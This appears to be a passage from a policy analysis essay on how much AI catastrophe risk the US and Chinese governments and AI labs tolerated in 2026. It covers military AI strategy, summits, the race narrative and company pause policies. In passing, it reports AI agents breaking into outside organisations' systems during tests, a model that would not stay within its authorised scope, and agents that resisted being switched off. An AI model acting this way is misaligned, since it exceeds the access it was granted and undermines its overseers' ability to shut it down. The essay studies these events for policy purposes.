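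Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Trump's advisers did not defend these policies by saying that the danger was worth it. Officials who expected ordinary commercial competition had little reason to think they were risking humanity's survival, so the repeal is better evidence that they thought the risk was low than that they accepted a high one.

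The decision on chips fits the same reading. In December 2025 Trump approved export licences for certain advanced chips, and former Biden officials objected at once. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that their objections depended on superintelligence being close, and defended the sales on the ground that AI progress had reached a plateau. Events in 2026 have made that claim out of date. But the sales are hard to explain if Trump believed that a rival with better AI would soon dominate the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had described that fear in June 2025, warning that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage.

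### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the American armed forces. Lawyers at Holland & Knight write in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that it was one of three memoranda he issued that day to speed up the use of AI. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth tells his staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

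He never defines alignment. He is probably using the word in its usual AI sense, a system doing what its users intend. But elsewhere in the memorandum he uses forms of the word to mean that one policy agrees with another, as when he wants existing guidance to "align" with his directives. He could therefore mean that the armed forces should not wait until every office and plan fits together.

On either reading, Hegseth is discussing how fast to field AI, since the sentence comes just before an order to measure how quickly projects deploy it. He wants the armed forces to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so companies would already have built them. At that stage, poor alignment might lead a model to pick the wrong target, leak a secret or carry out an order in a way nobody wanted. Such failures could kill many people and might even start a war. But accepting the risk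 of such failures does not mean accepting a chance of human extinction, and people who quote the sentence as evidence that he did are reading too much into it.

It is still evidence that the armed forces tolerate more risk, because Hegseth concedes that the danger exists and tells his staff to accept it. He also weakens some of the checks on that danger. He wants officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", tells them to remove obstacles in areas that include testing and certification, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles that require it to be able to switch off AI that behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth does not withdraw that principle, but he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

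Read literally, the sentence would justify fielding any model, however badly aligned. Hegseth must have some limit, since nobody would field a weapon that attacked its own side half the time, but the memorandum does not indicate what that limit is.

The limit will matter more as the armed forces use AI for more tasks. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven projects, would use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another project would give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every classification level. If a later model were capable enough to escape human control, a department used to installing new models within 30 days would have very little time to notice.

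### Trump's statements and the two summits

In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain'* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He sounds as if he thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction, but he might just think that defeat is much more likely. If the chance of defeat is 30% and L is 0.9, the expected loss from defeat is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so defeat is the bigger risk for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 3%. If L is 0.2, defeat is the bigger risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 24%.

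Trump's own remarks that summer suggest he saw little danger. In August he said the United States was "way ahead" of China in AI, The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) reports. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a wide lead has room for precautions. A president who believed in both a wide lead and a serious danger would have lost little by slowing down, yet in September Trump rejected a slowdown and, the Associated Press reported, vowed never to "stifle" AI. He has also said that predictions of AI killing people "won't happen", according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). RadarOnline, a celebrity news site, doesn't date the remark, so the quotation deserves some caution. Trump may also have been talking for effect, but if he meant what he said, he was not knowingly accepting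 much risk.

Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 25 September. The American trade representative said the meeting brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. They did agree to keep talking about AI and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) calls a safety channel.

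Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The promises are voluntary and nobody can enforce them in court. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. These steps suggest that the White House took the danger somewhat more seriously than before. They are weak evidence of how much risk it would accept, because an audit causes almost no delay. The accord would be stronger evidence if it required a company to stop when an auditor found a problem.

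Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. In Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails". He said the problem with superintelligence is that "it may be too super". According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

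The remark suggests that Trump's estimate of the risk had gone up, although he had other reasons to change his tone. NPR reports that technology outages had been growing in the United States and had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Trump still wanted to build more data centres, and said he would penalise American companies that built theirs abroad.

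The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not define "major", so the War Department could probably keep using AI agents at many points in the kill chain while claiming to respect the agreement.

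The United States tightened its limits on exports of AI chips just before the summit, and Trump said afterwards that he wanted China to have only "older chips", or perhaps none. This reversal might mean that he had come to see a lead in AI as decisive, but it might also have had other causes.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about getting industries to use AI, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it.

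Public plans are weak evidence, since a government could hide a superintelligence project, but it would be harder to hide where its chips were going. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, and Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather China's computing power in one place. Chinese companies also spend much less. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Some of the gap is due to American export controls, so low spending doesn't prove that China lacks the ambition. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American fixation on AGI with China's competition on several fronts. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher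 quoted in Transformer, lists these as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Chinese officials worry about AI, but often about dangers other than extinction. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing nevertheless refused to slow down. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering" and more immediately fears that people will use AI to destabilise society. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, sees China's AI race as inseparable from the aim of keeping the Communist Party in control.

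This concern could make the Party careful about superintelligence. A government that wants to control everything has a selfish reason not to build something it can't control, whatever it thinks of humanity's long-term future. But the same concern could push the Party towards AI that watches and censors people, and could make an American victory look intolerable.

Some Chinese institutions discuss the risk of losing control of AI. *What the West has not understood about AI safety in China* (Samm Sacks, 2026) describes a September report on advanced AI linked to the country's internet regulator. The report discusses a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. It followed a safety framework from China's main standards body, written partly in response to AI agents that had resisted being switched off.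 Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, thinks Western commentators ignore such work when they claim that China cares only about protecting the Party. She also thinks people use this claim to block safeguards in the United States.

In February, People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, interviewed the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who expects the current way of training models on human feedback to fail for superintelligence. He would rather slow down a little and make AI safe than rush and bring humanity to ruin. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In July, the Party journal *Qiushi* ran a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* (roughly, "Let technology always remain a human tool"). Articles like these show what the Party lets people say in public, but not what it will do.

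When Chinese authorities have asked for a slower pace, they have had reasons other than catastrophic risk. On 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about how fast they bring AI into industries with many workers. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* calls this new, but explains that the purpose was to protect jobs and that the government still strongly supports the spread of AI. A month later Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute with ties to Chinese intelligence, complained that technology was developing faster than institutions. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he called for more Party leadership, faster lawmaking, less dependence on foreign technology and a national AI system to detect threats. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked Americans for debating whether to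 slow AI "arbitrarily".

From the outside, the Chinese state appears to be neither racing to superintelligence nor holding back. An American government deciding whether to slow down mainly needs to know whether China would slow down too. That can't be determined from the record, because neither side has made the other a serious offer. China might accept a mutual limit even if it rejects unilateral American advice.

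### Who promoted the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have traced how American technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, company policy papers, lobbying campaigns and testimony to Congress from 2017 onwards. They compare this argument with the policies and contracts the companies wanted. Transformer's article, by one of the four, is largely based on their study.

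In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the White House for the Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

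Tracing an argument in this way can show who made it and what they stood to gain, but not how much difference they made, since officials might have adopted the same policies anyway. A researcher looking for self-interested uses of the China argument will also find plenty. The researchers have connections of their own. The article discloses that Shakeel Hashim, one of the four, edits Transformer, and that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research groups the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy.

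The study is most useful for judging testimony. If a company gains from warning about China whether or not China is racing, it will probably issue the warning in both cases, so the warning is weak evidence that China is racing. The same goes for a company that gains from denying the threat. Nvidia, for example, called export controls "misguided" and wanted to sell chips to China.

A threat that people promote for profit can still be real, and Transformer concedes that some of the promoters have legitimate concerns. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports testimony that Chinese actors have copied American models through distillation and stolen trade secrets, and that Iran has attacked American forces with weapons that use Chinese AI. Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that people in China used its models for apparently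 covert campaigns to influence American arguments about AI. OpenAI has an interest in that debate, although it can see how people use its models and outsiders can't. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real but thinks Washington has misunderstood them. This evidence supports the claim that a Chinese lead would be bad for the United States, but it doesn't show that China is close to superintelligence or racing to build it.

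Biden's officials also cited the AI race to justify keeping chips from China, while Trump's cited it to justify selling them. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that the race narrative encourages companies to stay ahead but also tempts the government to review and license their models in the name of national security. Belief in a race therefore doesn't determine how much danger a government will accept, but it may make cooperation harder. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

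Wang has since changed his emphasis. In November 2026 he warned, as Meta's chief AI officer, that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, had already warned about gambling with loss of control, so he probably held both fears in 2025 and has become more worried about losing control as that risk has come closer.

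### Pauses that depend on the lead

Companies have written down more than governments about when they would stop AI development. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a new policy. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

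Of everything in the record, this policy change comes closest to showing that a close rival raises the risk a developer tolerates. Anthropic had promised to stop if a model's safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors were doing. Under the new policy, it could go ahead with the same model, at the same risk, because a competitor was close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team similarly gives up precautions as its lead shrinks. But the old promise never expressed the tolerated risk as a probability, and nobody knows how firm it was, because Anthropic had not had to keep it when doing so was very expensive.

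Six months later both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of its training, announced on 18 August, and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

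These companies gave up time in a close race, which a simple reading of the game models would not predict. The first pauses were short, though. If the American lead over China was six to nine months, two weeks was 5% to 8% of it, and only part of one company's work had stopped. A company also loses less ground by pausing when its nearest competitor pauses too, as happened in August. And a company whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so it may have to stop even if it cares little about the risk to humanity. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September is better evidence of caution, because nobody could say in advance how much of its lead the company would lose.

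The pauses are consistent with Anthropic's new policy, which sets out when Anthropic would have to stop and leaves it free to stop at other times. Together, the pauses and the policy suggest that developers will pause for weeks after a visible incident but are reluctant to commit in advance to pausing for months.

### What the public would accept

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development for more safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer such rules.

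More recent polls had similar results, though respondents were not asked to make a choice. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a March 2026 Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from around the end of September, three in four respondents thought AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm.

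Such answers don't reveal a value for L or a tolerated risk. Gallup's respondents weighed rules against speed in general, and might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a Chinese victory. Data security is also a much more familiar worry than extinction. A pollster could adapt the randomised test suggested for RAND's exercises, but should also offer an agreement with China as an option. Americans in 1950 supported building the hydrogen bomb and also wanted to try for an agreement first, so a poll with only one of those options would have misrepresented them.

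### Several changes at once

American policy moved towards speed until early 2026, but by November, with much more capable AI, Trump was talking about guardrails. This is some evidence against the simple claim that governments become steadily less careful as they approach a decisive capability. It doesn't show that the US came to tolerate less risk, because its estimate of the risk may have risen faster than its tolerance. For example, a government might raise the maximum risk of catastrophe it will accept from 5% to 15% as its rival catches up, while its estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 20%. It would race at first and slow down later, even though the risk it would accept had tripled.

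Too much else happened in the same months for anyone to separate the causes. AI systems began to do much of the work of building their successors, agents attacked real organisations, and several prominent people in the industry changed what they said in public. The United States also held midterm elections, and a scandal disrupted its chip policy. There is no comparison case in which the US government saw AI improve just as fast while China stayed far behind.

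Officials may have privately discussed numbers for the chance of catastrophe they would accept. Decades later, historians could read the letters and minutes Truman's advisers left, along with Smyth's handwritten "I don't know". If similar papers exist for 2026, they might show whether anyone in the White House or Beijing asked what chance would be too high.
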